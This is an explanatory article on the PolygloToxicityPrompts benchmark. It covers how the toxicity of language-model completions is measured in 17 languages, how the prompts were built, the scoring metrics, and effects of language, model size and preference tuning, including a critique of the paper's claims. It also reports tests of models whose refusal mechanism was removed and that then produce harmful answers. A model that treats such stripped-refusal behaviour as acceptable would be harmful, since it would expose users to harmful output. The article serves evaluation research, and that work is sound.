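# PolygloToxicityPrompts: measuring toxic text generation by language models in 17 languages

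## How the prompts were collected and how a model is scored

PolygloToxicityPrompts (PTP) is a benchmark that measures how much toxic text language models produce in 17 languages. It contains about 425,000 prompts, which are openings of texts, most of them from web pages. A model continues each prompt, and an automatic classifier scores the result for toxicity. A group from Carnegie Mellon University and Ai2, a non-profit AI institute, built PTP because existing tests were overwhelmingly in English, while people all over the world were already using language models. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the benchmark and the tests run on 62 models. The languages are Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Swedish.

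### Toxic degeneration and the English set that came first

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text in very large collections of writing, some of which is abusive or obscene. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) studied "toxic degeneration", in which a model is given the start of a text, called a prompt, and continues it with something toxic. They took about 100,000 sentences from English web pages that Reddit users had linked to, cut each sentence in half, and had five models complete every first half 25 times. GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model, wrote at least one toxic completion for 87% of the toxic prompts and, surprisingly, for half of the non-toxic ones. Further training on clean text cut the older GPT-2's rate on non-toxic prompts from 48% to 23%, but nothing the team tried brought it to zero.

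All five were base models, trained only to predict text. By 2024, most people who used a language model used one with further training. An instruction-tuned model is also trained on examples of instructions being followed, and a preference-tuned model is trained on judgements of which of two answers is better. PTP's experiments cover all three kinds.

The cheap way to test other languages was to translate RealToxicityPrompts. In Ai2's announcement, *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), the team objects that sets translated from English make models look less toxic than they are, and that prompts from real text in each language bring out more toxicity. It is not hard to see why that might be. A translated sentence carries over the insults and targets of the English-speaking web, so expressions that only a Korean or a Pole would find offensive never come up. (The makers of another set, *RTP-LX*,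 had people adapt prompts for 28 languages, and designed part of it to catch toxic language specific to a culture.)

Machine translation can also add toxic words that the original did not contain, an error that *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the paper on Meta's translation system NLLB, calls "added toxicity". *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) checked translations of some 472,000 English sentences into 164 languages. The rate of added toxicity ranged from 0% to 5% depending on the language, and the languages with the highest rates tended to be those with little training data.

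### The tool that scores the text

The team used Perspective API, a free online classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, both to select PTP's prompts and to score what the models wrote. It gives each text a number from 0 to 1, which Jigsaw intends as the probability that the text is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. A score of 0.9 therefore indicates more confidence that a text is toxic than a score of 0.6 does, but not necessarily a nastier text.

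Perspective was a common choice. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) call it the de facto standard and count 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models. They also list serious faults, including that it scored only the first 501 characters of a text.

*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the multilingual model behind the service. The model reads raw bytes, while most language models use a fixed vocabulary, and this makes it harder to evade with misspellings and emoji. Jigsaw first trained it on unlabelled text, half from online discussion comments and half from a web collection called mC4. It then trained the model on 38 million comments labelled by human annotators and heavily skewed towards English. The labelled comments were mainly in PTP's 17 languages and in Hindi written in Latin letters. PTP covers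 only the languages its scoring tool could handle, which leaves out most of the world's less-resourced languages.

### From web page to prompt

The raw material was more than 100 million documents from two collections, mC4 and The Pile. *mT5* (Xue, Constant and colleagues, 2020) introduced mC4, which covers 101 languages and was assembled from 71 monthly scrapes by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The Pile is a large collection of mostly English writing. For The Pile, the team started with a selection of toxic text that the researcher Tomek Korbak had already extracted and published.

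Jain and colleagues obtained a Perspective score for each document (the service accepts at most 20 kilobytes of text at a time) and sorted the documents of each language into four equal bands:

- below 0.25
- 0.25 to 0.5
- 0.5 to 0.75
- 0.75 and above

They drew 6,250 documents from each band, for 25,000 per language and 425,000 in total. They cut every document at its middle character. The first half became the prompt, and the second half stays in the data as the human author's original continuation. The prompts average about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with fewer than 12 in RealToxicityPrompts, so a model tested on PTP has several paragraphs of context instead of half a sentence.

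The documentation published with *PolygloToxicityPrompts* by the GitHub account kpriyanshu256 includes a sample record. The document is a 284-character text from a local police department's website, consisting of topic tags and the names of other police forces. It is cut mechanically after character 142, inside the word "County", so the prompt ends with "Montgomery C". The whole document scores 0.004, the prompt 0.016 and the original continuation 0.005.

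The record also shows that the toxicity band describes the whole document, not the prompt. If all the abuse in a document comes in its second half, the document can be in the top band even though the prompt is innocuous. This happened often in RealToxicityPrompts, where Gehman and colleagues used the same four bands. Half of their sentences came from the two upper bands, but only about 22% of the resulting prompts scored 0.5 or more, because the toxicity was usually in only one half of the sentence. PTP's documents are much longer and may be more uniform, but that does not guarantee that each language has 12,500 toxic prompts.

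The equal bands also make PTP's prompts far more toxic than the web as a whole. Toxic text is rare online, which is why both teams deliberately over-collected it. A model's PTP score is useful for comparing it with other models on the same prompts, but it is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would see toxic output.

### The shortage of toxic text, and the translations that filled it

In some languages the upper bands were very hard to fill, because the makers of mC4 had already removed every page containing a word from Shutterstock's public blocklist, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*. In nine languages (Arabic, Czech, Dutch, French, Indonesian, Italian, Korean, Polish and Swedish), less than 0.01% of documents were toxic. At that rate, finding 12,500 toxic documents in one of these languages would require scoring more than 125 million pages, while the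 whole project gathered a little over 100 million across all 17 languages.

The blocklist probably doesn't fully explain the shortages. Indonesian ran short even though the blocklist has no Indonesian section, while German, Spanish, Hindi and Russian have sections and did not run short. The length of each section and the amount of text mC4 holds in each language presumably matter too.

Jain and colleagues filled the gap by machine-translating about 70,000 toxic samples with NLLB. Their own objection to translated benchmarks could apply here too. They respond that translations make up only 16.8% of PTP, and that the toxicity scores of the originals and their translations correlate at 0.725.

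Translations make up 16.8% of the 425,000 prompts, or about 71,400, but they are all in nine of the 17 languages. Those nine languages have 25,000 prompts each, so translations account for about 32% of their 225,000 prompts, a share the paper does not report. The team translated toxic samples to fill the toxic end of the scale. If all the translations fall in the two upper bands, which hold 112,500 prompts across the nine languages, they make up over 60% of the prompts in those bands.

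| | Prompts | Share that is translated |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 languages | 425,000 | 16.8% |
| The nine languages that ran short | 225,000 | about 32% |
| Their two upper bands, if these hold all the translations | 112,500 | about 63% |

A correlation of 0.725 between the toxicity scores of original texts and their translations is too loose to establish that translation leaves toxicity intact. If it is an ordinary linear correlation, the original's score accounts for about half of the variation in the translation's score (0.725 squared is 0.53). The correlation also doesn't indicate whether translations are milder or harsher overall, since it would stay the same if every translation scored 0.1 lower than its original.

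Jain and colleagues call PTP's prompts "naturally occurring", meaning they come from text that people published, not from a template, a model or a deliberate attack. This is true of the prompts in English, German, Spanish, Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian and Chinese. In the other nine languages, it is true of the prompts in the lower half of the toxicity scale and perhaps a little over a third of those in the upper half. Some of the difference between a model's Czech and Russian scores may therefore arise because many of the toxic Czech prompts are translations, while the Russian ones are not.

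### What the toxic prompts contain

Jain and colleagues also ran the English prompts through Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, because Perspective's main score does not distinguish between a threat, a slur and pornography. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023, *Llama Guard*) built the classifier by further training the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model, on annotated prompts and answers. They used three quarters of their just under 14,000 examples for training and the rest for testing. Llama Guard labels a text "safe" or "unsafe" and assigns unsafe texts to one or more of six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, drugs, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning.

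Llama Guard labelled 8,279 of the 25,000 English prompts unsafe, about a third. Of these, 7,823 were unsafe for sexual content and 456 for the other five categories combined. So when PTP tests a model on a toxic English prompt, the prompt is very often sexually explicit. Hate speech and threats are a small minority by this count.

The exact numbers may be off. Sexual content was one of the smaller categories in Llama Guard's own data, with 283 annotated prompts compared with 1,750 for violence and 3,915 for crime, so its classifications of sexual content rest on fewer examples. Its makers also designed it for conversations between a user and an assistant, not for halves of web pages. It may label merely rude insults as safe, because none of its six categories covers rudeness. But one category outnumbers the rest by 17 to 1, so these errors would have to be very large to change the overall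 picture.

### Three ways to summarise the scores

A model writes several completions for each prompt, and Perspective scores each one. With N prompts and k completions per prompt, s(i, j) is the score of completion j of prompt i. PTP summarizes these scores in three numbers.

**Average Toxicity (AT)** is the mean over all completions of all prompts:

AT = (1 / Nk) × Σᵢ Σⱼ s(i, j)

**Expected Maximum Toxicity (EMT)** takes only the worst completion of each prompt and averages those:

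EMT = (1 / N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ s(i, j)

**Empirical Probability (EP)** is the share of prompts for which at least one completion reaches 0.5:

EP = (number of prompts i with maxⱼ s(i, j) ≥ 0.5) / N

Suppose a model writes three completions for each of two prompts. The completions of the first prompt score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and those of the second score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The six scores sum to 1.5, so AT is 1.5 / 6 = 0.25. The highest score is 0.6 for the first prompt and 0.4 for the second, so EMT is (0.6 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.5. Only the first prompt has a completion that scores at least 0.5, so EP is 1 / 2 = 0.5.

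A different model that scored exactly 0.25 on all six completions would also have an AT of 0.25, but its EMT would be 0.25 and its EP zero. AT therefore doesn't distinguish a model that is usually mild but occasionally offensive from one that is always faintly disagreeable. The difference matters a great deal to someone running a public chatbot, since a single bad answer can do the damage.

EMT and EP come from Gehman and colleagues, and both depend on k, the number of completions. The more completions a model writes, the more toxic the worst one will be. With no prompt, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.44 over 25 completions and 0.65 over 100. AT does not depend on k in this way, so it is safer to compare across studies, provided that the prompts and other settings are the same.

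### The test settings and the release

PolygloToxicityPrompts tested 62 models on PTP-small, a sample of 5,000 prompts per language, because running every model on all 425,000 prompts would have taken a lot of computation. Each model generated 10 completions per prompt, each up to 512 tokens long, for a total of 850,000 completions for a model tested in all 17 languages. The temperature, which controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one, was 0.7. This gives some variety among the 10 completions without making them incoherent.

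Almost all of these settings differ from those of RealToxicityPrompts, the English predecessor, which used 25 completions of at most 20 tokens. PTP's fewer completions should lower EMT and EP, while its longer completions leave more room for toxic text. The prompts also differ. A model's scores on the two benchmarks are therefore not comparable, even though the metrics have the same names.

Jain and colleagues released the dataset, the code and a leaderboard. The data consist of the full set, PTP-small, and a further 1,000 prompts per language from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. According to kpriyanshu256's documentation, the set is for evaluation only, and developers should not use it to train models for alignment. The leaderboard, ToxicityPrompts' *PTP* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, was still running in August 2025, though its files had not changed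 for about a year. The code includes a script that takes a model name and a language, generates the completions and sends each one to Perspective for scoring. The scoring step will stop working after 31 December 2026, when Perspective closes, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

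## The effect of language and of model size

The abstract of *PolygloToxicityPrompts* reports, from two experiments, that toxicity rises as language resources decrease or model size increases. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) repeat the result in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Hartvigsen also worked on the earlier paper). The tables in *PolygloToxicityPrompts* support it only weakly. The claim about language probably rests on Indonesian alone, and the claim about size holds mainly for small base models. All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't cover newer models.

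### Scores by language

Jain and colleagues compared languages using three kinds of multilingual model. GPT-3.5-Turbo was an OpenAI model from 2023, Aya101 is an open model that follows instructions in 101 languages, and Bloomz is a family of open instruction-tuned models in several sizes. Toxicity was lowest in Russian and Dutch and highest in Hindi and Czech. The team attributed the Hindi result to how little Hindi most training collections contain and how little safety tuning developers do in it. They supported this with the averages for high-, medium- and low-resource languages. In the table, AT is average toxicity and EP is the share of prompts with at least one toxic completion.

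| Model | AT, high | AT, medium | AT, low | EP, high | EP, medium | EP, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.197 | 0.207 | 0.216 | 0.264 | 0.287 | 0.271 |
| Aya101 | 0.179 | 0.203 | 0.212 | 0.340 | 0.350 | 0.394 |
| bloomz-560m | 0.142 | 0.157 | 0.163 | 0.272 | 0.239 | 0.311 |
| bloomz-1b1 | 0.176 | 0.168 | 0.198 | 0.345 | 0.285 | 0.377 |
| bloomz-1b7 | 0.179 | 0.169 | 0.230 | 0.349 | 0.279 | 0.433 |
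| bloomz-3b | 0.173 | 0.164 | 0.219 | 0.331 | 0.268 | 0.416 |
| bloomz-7b1 | 0.182 | 0.169 | 0.222 | 0.342 | 0.289 | 0.416 |

Every model has its highest AT in the low-resource column, which is the best evidence for the claim. But AT rises steadily from high- to medium- to low-resource languages only for GPT-3.5-Turbo, Aya101 and the smallest Bloomz. The other four Bloomz models have their lowest AT in the medium-resource column. EP rises steadily only for Aya101. Jain and colleagues wrote that they reported mostly AT because all their metrics showed similar trends, but the trends in AT and EP differ here.

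The differences are also small. Cohen's d is a common measure of such differences. It divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. A d of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. GPT-3.5-Turbo's AT differs by 0.019 between the high and low groups, with a standard deviation of about 0.21, so its d is roughly 0.09. For bloomz-7b1, d is about 0.2.

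### Which languages count as low-resource

The three levels come from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six classes, numbered 0 to 5. It counted the labelled datasets in two large catalogues and used Wikipedia pages to measure unlabelled text. Class 5 languages have plenty of both. Class 4 languages have a comparable amount of unlabelled text but fewer labelled datasets, and class 3 languages have a strong web presence but too little labelled data. About 88% of languages are in class 0, with almost no data.

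PTP's languages all belong to the top three classes, so Jain and colleagues called class 5 high-resource, class 4 medium-resource and class 3 low-resource. Even a "low-resource" language in PTP is therefore among roughly the best-supported 2% of the world's languages.

Class 5 has only seven members, and PTP includes all of them: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese and Spanish. *Rethinking what Matters* (2025), a paper on transferring skills between languages, lists Dutch, Hindi, Italian, Korean, Polish, Portuguese and Russian in class 4 and Indonesian in class 3. That leaves Czech and Swedish, which have long-established collections of labelled data and almost certainly belong in class 4. The low-resource group therefore has at most three members, and Indonesian is almost certainly the only one.

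So the finding is narrower, roughly that seven models wrote somewhat more toxic text after Indonesian prompts than, on average, after prompts in better-resourced languages. That may well be true, but a single language can differ from the rest for many reasons besides its resources.

Another problem is that the medium group, which contains Hindi, Russian and Dutch, includes languages from both ends of the toxicity ranking. Resource level can't explain a difference in toxicity between languages at the same level. The group averages also don't support Jain and colleagues' suggestion about Hindi, because a high Hindi score raises the medium group's average, not the low group's.

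Their explanation for Hindi could still be right, because Joshi's classes don't measure how much Hindi a particular model saw in training or how much safety tuning its developers did in Hindi. Safety tuning outside English seems scarce. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) looked at 24 top-ranked models with published system reports. Twenty supported a wide range of languages, but the developers of only five reported safety training and adversarial testing in multiple languages.

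Yong and colleagues also warn that averages across languages can hide very poor results in individual languages. Vicuna, an early open chatbot, averaged 69.3 for harmlessness on a test in ten languages but scored 18.4 in Bengali. PTP's average for medium-resource languages has the same weakness, since it combines Hindi with Russian.

### Each language has its own prompts

PTP's Hindi prompts come from Hindi web pages and its Russian prompts from Russian ones. The four toxicity bands make the mix of scores similar across languages but don't control for topic. One language's toxic pages might be mostly pornography and another's mostly political abuse, and models may react differently to the two. Both Indonesian prompts that Jain and colleagues print as examples describe pornographic videos, though two examples are very weak evidence about the other 24,998.

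Machine-translated prompts don't explain why some languages rank near the top for toxicity and others near the bottom. Czech and Dutch both have such prompts, but they are near opposite ends of the ranking. Hindi and Russian have none, and they are just as far apart.

It helps to look at tests that put the same questions in every language. The makers of Aya101 machine-translated prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and Jain and colleagues note that they too found the least toxicity in Russian and Dutch. On the ten-language harmlessness test, which also used translated questions, Yong and colleagues list ChatGPT at 87.5 in Russian and 81.7 in Hindi, where higher is safer. The gap between Hindi and Russian is therefore probably not just an accident of PTP's prompts. It could still come partly from Perspective, which does not treat all languages equally. (ChatGPT scored only 79.0 in Japanese, a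 class 5 language, so resource level doesn't put this test's results in order either.)

Models also follow the tone of a prompt more closely in some languages than in others. Across the models in PTP, the correlation between prompt toxicity and completion toxicity was 0.60 in Czech and 0.59 in Hindi, but 0.36 in Russian. Because PTP deliberately oversamples toxic text, a model that copies the tone of its prompts will get a high toxicity score. This could account for much of the gap between languages.

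It is less clear why models would copy more in Hindi and Czech. Jain and colleagues suggest that models follow instructions poorly in these languages and so behave more like base models, which tend to match their input. But English also has a correlation of 0.60, and there they suggest that models match the input because they follow instructions so well. The idea is hard to test if both weak and strong instruction-following would lead to copying.

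### Model size

Earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models are more toxic. Meta's researchers found that toxicity increased with size in the Llama models, while Gehman and colleagues, who built RealToxicityPrompts, found that larger models were not necessarily more toxic. The usual measure of size is the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Across all the base models that Jain and colleagues tested, the correlation between parameter count and completion toxicity was 0.015. Squaring this correlation shows that size accounts for about 0.02% of the variation in toxicity. The correlation is statistically significant only because the number of completions is so large.

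Pooling unrelated models is a poor test of the effect of size, though, because models from different developers also differ in their training text and languages, and any of these differences could hide an effect of size or create a false one. The Pythia family allows a better test because its eight base models differ in size but were trained on the same data with the same other settings. Jain and colleagues ran all eight on PTP's English prompts.

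| Pythia model, parameters | AT | EP |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.210 | 0.375 |
| 160 million | 0.249 | 0.430 |
| 410 million | 0.295 | 0.467 |
| 1 billion | 0.312 | 0.487 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.318 | 0.485 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.323 | 0.486 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.328 | 0.497 |
| 12 billion | 0.328 | 0.493 |

Here toxicity clearly increases with model size, but the increase soon levels off. Going from 70 million to 1 billion parameters adds 0.102 to AT, while going from 1 billion to 12 billion, a similar multiple, adds only 0.016. Cohen's d is at least 0.3 between the smallest model and those with a billion parameters or more, but at most 0.1 between the 2.8-billion and 12-billion models. Llama 2's base models do show some increase at larger sizes, from 0.271 at 7 billion parameters to 0.298 at 13 billion in English, French, German and Spanish.

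Jain and colleagues propose that toxicity is a "long-tail phenomenon". Toxic text is rare in training data, and a small model can learn only the most common patterns. Models with more than about a billion parameters can learn rare patterns too, just as larger models memorise more of their training data. This would explain why toxicity rises with model size at first and then levels off.

A simpler explanation that fits the same results is that the 70-million-parameter model may score low just because it strays from the prompt. Larger models are better at keeping to the subject and tone of a long prompt, and many of PTP's prompts are toxic. Comparing the Pythia models on innocuous prompts only could help distinguish the two explanations. If larger models have learned more rare toxic patterns, their toxicity should rise on these prompts too, but if they are just better at imitating the prompt,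 it should stay low.

The trend disappears among models with further training. Llama 2-Chat's AT falls from about 0.095 at 7 billion parameters to 0.078 at 13 billion, then rises to 0.088 at 70 billion. Tulu 2-DPO, a preference-tuned family from Ai2, goes from 0.096 to 0.108 to 0.106 at the same sizes in English, French, German and Spanish, while in Italian it falls at each step. AT for the instruction-tuned versions of Swallow, a Japanese family, falls from 0.159 at 7 billion to 0.145 at 70 billion. Jain and colleagues say they have no conclusive answer for safety-tuned models, a qualification missing from the abstract. This qualification matters more than the Pythia result because most people use tuned models.

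### Completion length

PTP limits completions to 512 tokens, but their length still varies by model. On average, bloomz-560m wrote 96 characters, Aya101 wrote 209 and GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote 524. Across all languages, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the highest average toxicity (AT) of these multilingual models and bloomz-560m the lowest. Jain and colleagues suspect that Bloomz scored low because its completions were short and of poor quality.

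A longer text has more chances to contain something toxic. If every 100 characters had a 5% chance of including a toxic remark, whichever model wrote them, a 96-character completion would include one about 5% of the time and a 524-character completion about 24% of the time. But a single insult may raise the score of a short text more than that of a long one, because it makes up more of the text. It is therefore hard to guess how much length distorts the scores, and correcting for it would require scoring passages of equal length.

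The ranking of the models also depends on the metric. In the high-resource languages, GPT-3.5-Turbo has the highest AT of the seven models in the first table but the lowest EP, so its AT alone doesn't justify calling it the most toxic. Its ten completions for a prompt are probably more alike than those of the other models, so the worst is not much more toxic than the average.

Length could affect the comparison between languages if a model writes less in a language it knows badly. Character counts are also not equivalent across languages, since a Chinese sentence needs far fewer characters than its English translation. Among the results on model size, length seems most likely to have affected the increase in toxicity between the two smallest Bloomz models, from 0.142 to 0.176 in high-resource languages. Toxicity barely changes in the larger Bloomz models, so the increase may have more to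 do with the smallest model's short answers than with a growing tendency to toxicity. Length is probably less of a problem for Pythia, because base models usually keep writing until they reach the limit.

### Tests on newer models

The most useful recent evidence comes from *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026). It tested two sizes of Llama 3.1, a Meta model from 2024, on 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages. Other models wrote the requests from the same list of crimes and styles, so topics match across languages better than in PTP. Safety classifiers then judged whether each answer was harmful. The study tests whether models refuse dangerous requests, which is related to toxicity but not the same.

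| Llama 3.1, harmful answers | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Six higher-resource languages | 2.02% | 1.61% |
| Six lower-resource languages | 18.49% | 4.42% |

The language gap in the smaller model is much larger than any in PTP. Most of it comes from languages that PTP lacks, with Slovenian and Latvian both near 34%. Polish and Czech, both in the lower-resource group here, differ a lot, with Polish at 2.25% (better than Spanish) and Czech at 12.95%.

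Krasnodębska and colleagues also tested versions of the two models from which other developers had removed the refusal mechanism. These gave harmful answers about equally often in both groups, at 59.77% and 58.99% for the smaller model and 67.17% and 68.69% for the larger. We would expect this if safety tuning carries over badly to some languages, which is part of what Jain and colleagues suggested about Hindi. The result fits less well with the idea that scarce training text by itself makes a model more harmful.

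The result for model size goes against PTP's main finding. With the refusal mechanism in place, the 70-billion-parameter model gave fewer harmful answers than the 8-billion-parameter model in 10 of the 12 languages. The exceptions were Polish and English, where the rate rose from 0.60% to 3.29%.

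## The effect of alignment tuning and of the prompt itself

Tuning a model after its initial training usually affects its toxicity more than changing its size does. In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, base models have an average AT of 0.281. Instruction-tuned models (Cohen's d = 0.40) and preference-tuned models (d = 0.43) both score lower than base models, and the two kinds of tuned model hardly differ (d = 0.02).

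The group averages combine different models tested in different languages, so comparing each tuned model with its own base model is safer. The scores below for Llama 2, Mistral and StableLM are averages over English, French, German and Spanish. Swallow's are for Japanese and MPT's are for English.

| Base model | AT, base | AT, tuned | EP, base | EP, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13 billion (Chat) | 0.298 | 0.076 | 0.507 | 0.005 |
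| Llama 2, 7 billion (Chat) | 0.271 | 0.093 | 0.481 | 0.007 |
| StableLM 2, 1.6 billion (Zephyr) | 0.303 | 0.173 | 0.476 | 0.293 |
| Swallow, 7 billion (Instruct) | 0.311 | 0.159 | 0.520 | 0.454 |
| Mistral, 7 billion (Instruct) | 0.273 | 0.184 | 0.460 | 0.344 |
| MPT, 7 billion (Instruct) | 0.285 | 0.287 | 0.443 | 0.452 |

Llama-2-13b-chat is the least toxic of the 62 models, with an AT of 0.078 when Italian is included. Instruction tuning did not reduce MPT's toxicity. Tuning halved Swallow's AT but left its EP fairly high, at 0.454.

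Results for the Tulu 2 models, which are tuned versions of Llama 2, suggest that instruction tuning reduces AT more than preference tuning does. At 13 billion parameters, instruction tuning lowered AT from 0.298 to 0.135, and preference tuning then lowered it to 0.108. At 7 billion, instruction tuning lowered it from 0.271 to 0.087, and preference tuning then raised it slightly, to 0.096.

### Four methods of preference tuning

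Jain and colleagues also tested whether the method of preference tuning matters. They compared four:

- PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly.
- DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) skips the second model and uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.
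- KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) needs no pairs, only single answers labelled good or bad.
- IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) uses pairs as DPO does, but aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of widening it indefinitely.

DPO's formula is short enough to give here. For one pair of answers, training tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p_new(good) / p_old(good)) − log(p_new(bad) / p_old(bad))])

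Here p_old is the probability the model assigned to an answer before tuning, p_new is the probability it assigns now, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The setting β controls how far tuning may move the model from its original version. At the start, p_new equals p_old, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.693. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626 if the good answer becomes twice as likely and the bad one half as likely.

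The formula has no term for toxicity, so DPO makes a model less toxic only if the preferred answers in its training pairs tend to be less toxic than the rejected ones. The same is true of the other three methods.

### Does the method matter?

To isolate the effect of the preference-tuning method, Jain and colleagues compared versions of the same models that differed only in that method. They used Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters from the Archangel suite, tuned with PPO, DPO and KTO, and three versions of the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, tuned with DPO, IPO and KTO. The choice of method made almost no difference to AT (d below 0.1). They suggested that the preference data may matter more.

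However, the tuned Archangel models have ATs between 0.266 and 0.292, about the same as the average base model, and the TinyLlama models are at about 0.30. The results don't include the untuned versions of either, so we can't calculate how much the tuning reduced toxicity. It seems likely that none of the methods reduced it much, which would explain why they came out equal.

Archangel and TinyLlama also follow the tone of a prompt about as closely as models with no tuning. The correlation between prompt toxicity and completion toxicity is 0.68 for Archangel, 0.74 for TinyLlama and 0.71 for the Pythia base models, all of which were tested only in English. For preference-tuned models in general, it is 0.49. Archangel and TinyLlama make up roughly half of the preference-tuned models in the study, which may partly explain why preference tuning looks no better than instruction tuning overall.

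Archangel's training data could explain its high scores. The model card *archangel dpo llama13b* lists SHP, Anthropic HH and Open Assistant as its preference datasets. SHP has 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments, and the preferred comment in each pair is the one that was posted later but got a higher Reddit score. In *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)*, kawine explains that the labels are meant to show which comment is more helpful, not which is less harmful. Kawine also warns against using SHP to reduce harm, because it lacks the toxic content needed for this, and recommends part of Anthropic HH instead. Archangel's data therefore included some preferences about harm, but possibly too few to have much effect.

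The tuning itself was also weak or unusual in places. The experiments behind Archangel, described in *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), used a simplified version of PPO that gave every preferred answer in the existing data a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1. It trained no second model and never had the language model write new answers. This makes it much more like DPO than like the PPO that OpenAI used for its early chatbots, so the test provides little evidence about full PPO.

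Ethayarajh and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the models' answers for helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, preference tuning brought "virtually no gains" over supervised tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers. At 13 billion, DPO and the simplified PPO did better than some other methods, but the Archangel models of that size are about as toxic on PTP as an average base model.

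TinyLlama's tuning was very light. The developer abideen, in *Heimer-ipo-TinyLlama-1.1B*, lists 50 training steps with eight examples each, or 400 examples if the training ran on a single processor. The examples came from Intel's Orca dataset, according to abideen's *TinyLlama Alignment*. Training on 400 examples is unlikely to have made the tuning methods look very different from one another.

The suggestion that data matters more than method is plausible, but this experiment couldn't establish it, because the data stayed the same within each family. A better test would also change the data while keeping the method the same.

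### Training on examples of toxicity

More recent work shows that preference tuning can greatly reduce toxicity on PTP when the tuning data is about toxicity. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) tuned several base models on 2,000 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text, then tested them on about 1,500 English PTP prompts that were especially likely to produce toxic completions. They scored only the first 10 tokens of each completion, using an open-source classifier called Detoxify, so the numbers aren't comparable with the ATs above.

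| Toxicity on PTP prompts | Untuned | Supervised tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.643 | 0.507 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.614 | 0.590 | 0.376 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.552 | 0.527 | 0.372 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.459 | 0.407 | 0.256 |

DPO cut toxicity by roughly a third to a half, with far less data than Archangel's, which supports the idea that the content of the data matters. But the method mattered too, since supervised tuning on the same data reduced toxicity much less. That may be because supervised tuning only gives a model good answers to imitate, while DPO also makes bad answers less likely. So if the choice of method doesn't matter, that is probably true only among methods that use both good and bad answers. Duan and colleagues didn't compare DPO with PPO, KTO or IPO.

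Krasnodębska and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the Llama 3.1 models without a refusal mechanism. They used DPO with pairs in which the preferred answer was always a refusal of a harmful request. Before this, the models gave unsafe completions to roughly 20% of prompts from PTP and RTP-LX in each language, and afterwards to fewer than 5%. The training requests concerned crimes and other harms and looked nothing like halves of web pages, so what a model learns from refusals can carry over to quite different prompts. (Safety classifiers did the judging here too.)

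### Human and AI feedback

Preference data can come from people or from another language model that picks the better answer. Jain and colleagues compared the two sources using two tuned versions of Google's Gemma 7B. Google trained gemma-7b-it on human preferences, while zephyr-7b-gemma-v0.1 was trained on AI preferences. The model trained on AI preferences was less toxic in English but more toxic in other languages.

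The published averages differ very little. In high-resource languages, AT is 0.133 for gemma-7b-it and 0.136 for the Zephyr model, which gives a d of about 0.03. The AT averages are the same in medium-resource languages, but EP there favours Zephyr, the model trained on AI feedback (0.140 compared with 0.168). Whether human feedback was better outside English therefore depends on the metric.

Besides the source of their feedback, the two models differ in the teams that tuned them and the examples those teams used. The Zephyr model was also tuned with DPO, which Jain and colleagues note can weaken a model's abilities in languages other than English. Both sets of preferences were entirely in English, so the results in other languages mostly measure how well English training transfers.

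Safety tuning in one language doesn't always transfer well to others. When Krasnodębska and colleagues tuned their 70-billion-parameter model only on English refusals, it gave harmful answers to 0.05% of their English test requests but 19.80% of the Slovenian ones. Tuning on all 12 languages reduced the Slovenian figure to 1.47%. The 8-billion-parameter model refused more consistently after English-only tuning, but it answered in the user's language much less often in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Dan and colleagues add that preferences learned in English can work badly in other cultures, and that efforts to reduce toxicity can suppress harmless dialect or talk about identity. AT can't detect this suppression, because it simply falls when a model avoids such language.

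Jain and colleagues also question the English result because AI raters' judgments of toxicity may be closer to Perspective's than human judgments are. A model trained on AI preferences could therefore score well partly because it learned to avoid what Perspective detects. AI-written data may also contain too little veiled toxicity, such as insults that use no offensive words. Human ratings of the two models' completions could help settle this, but the study included none.

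### How closely completions follow the prompt

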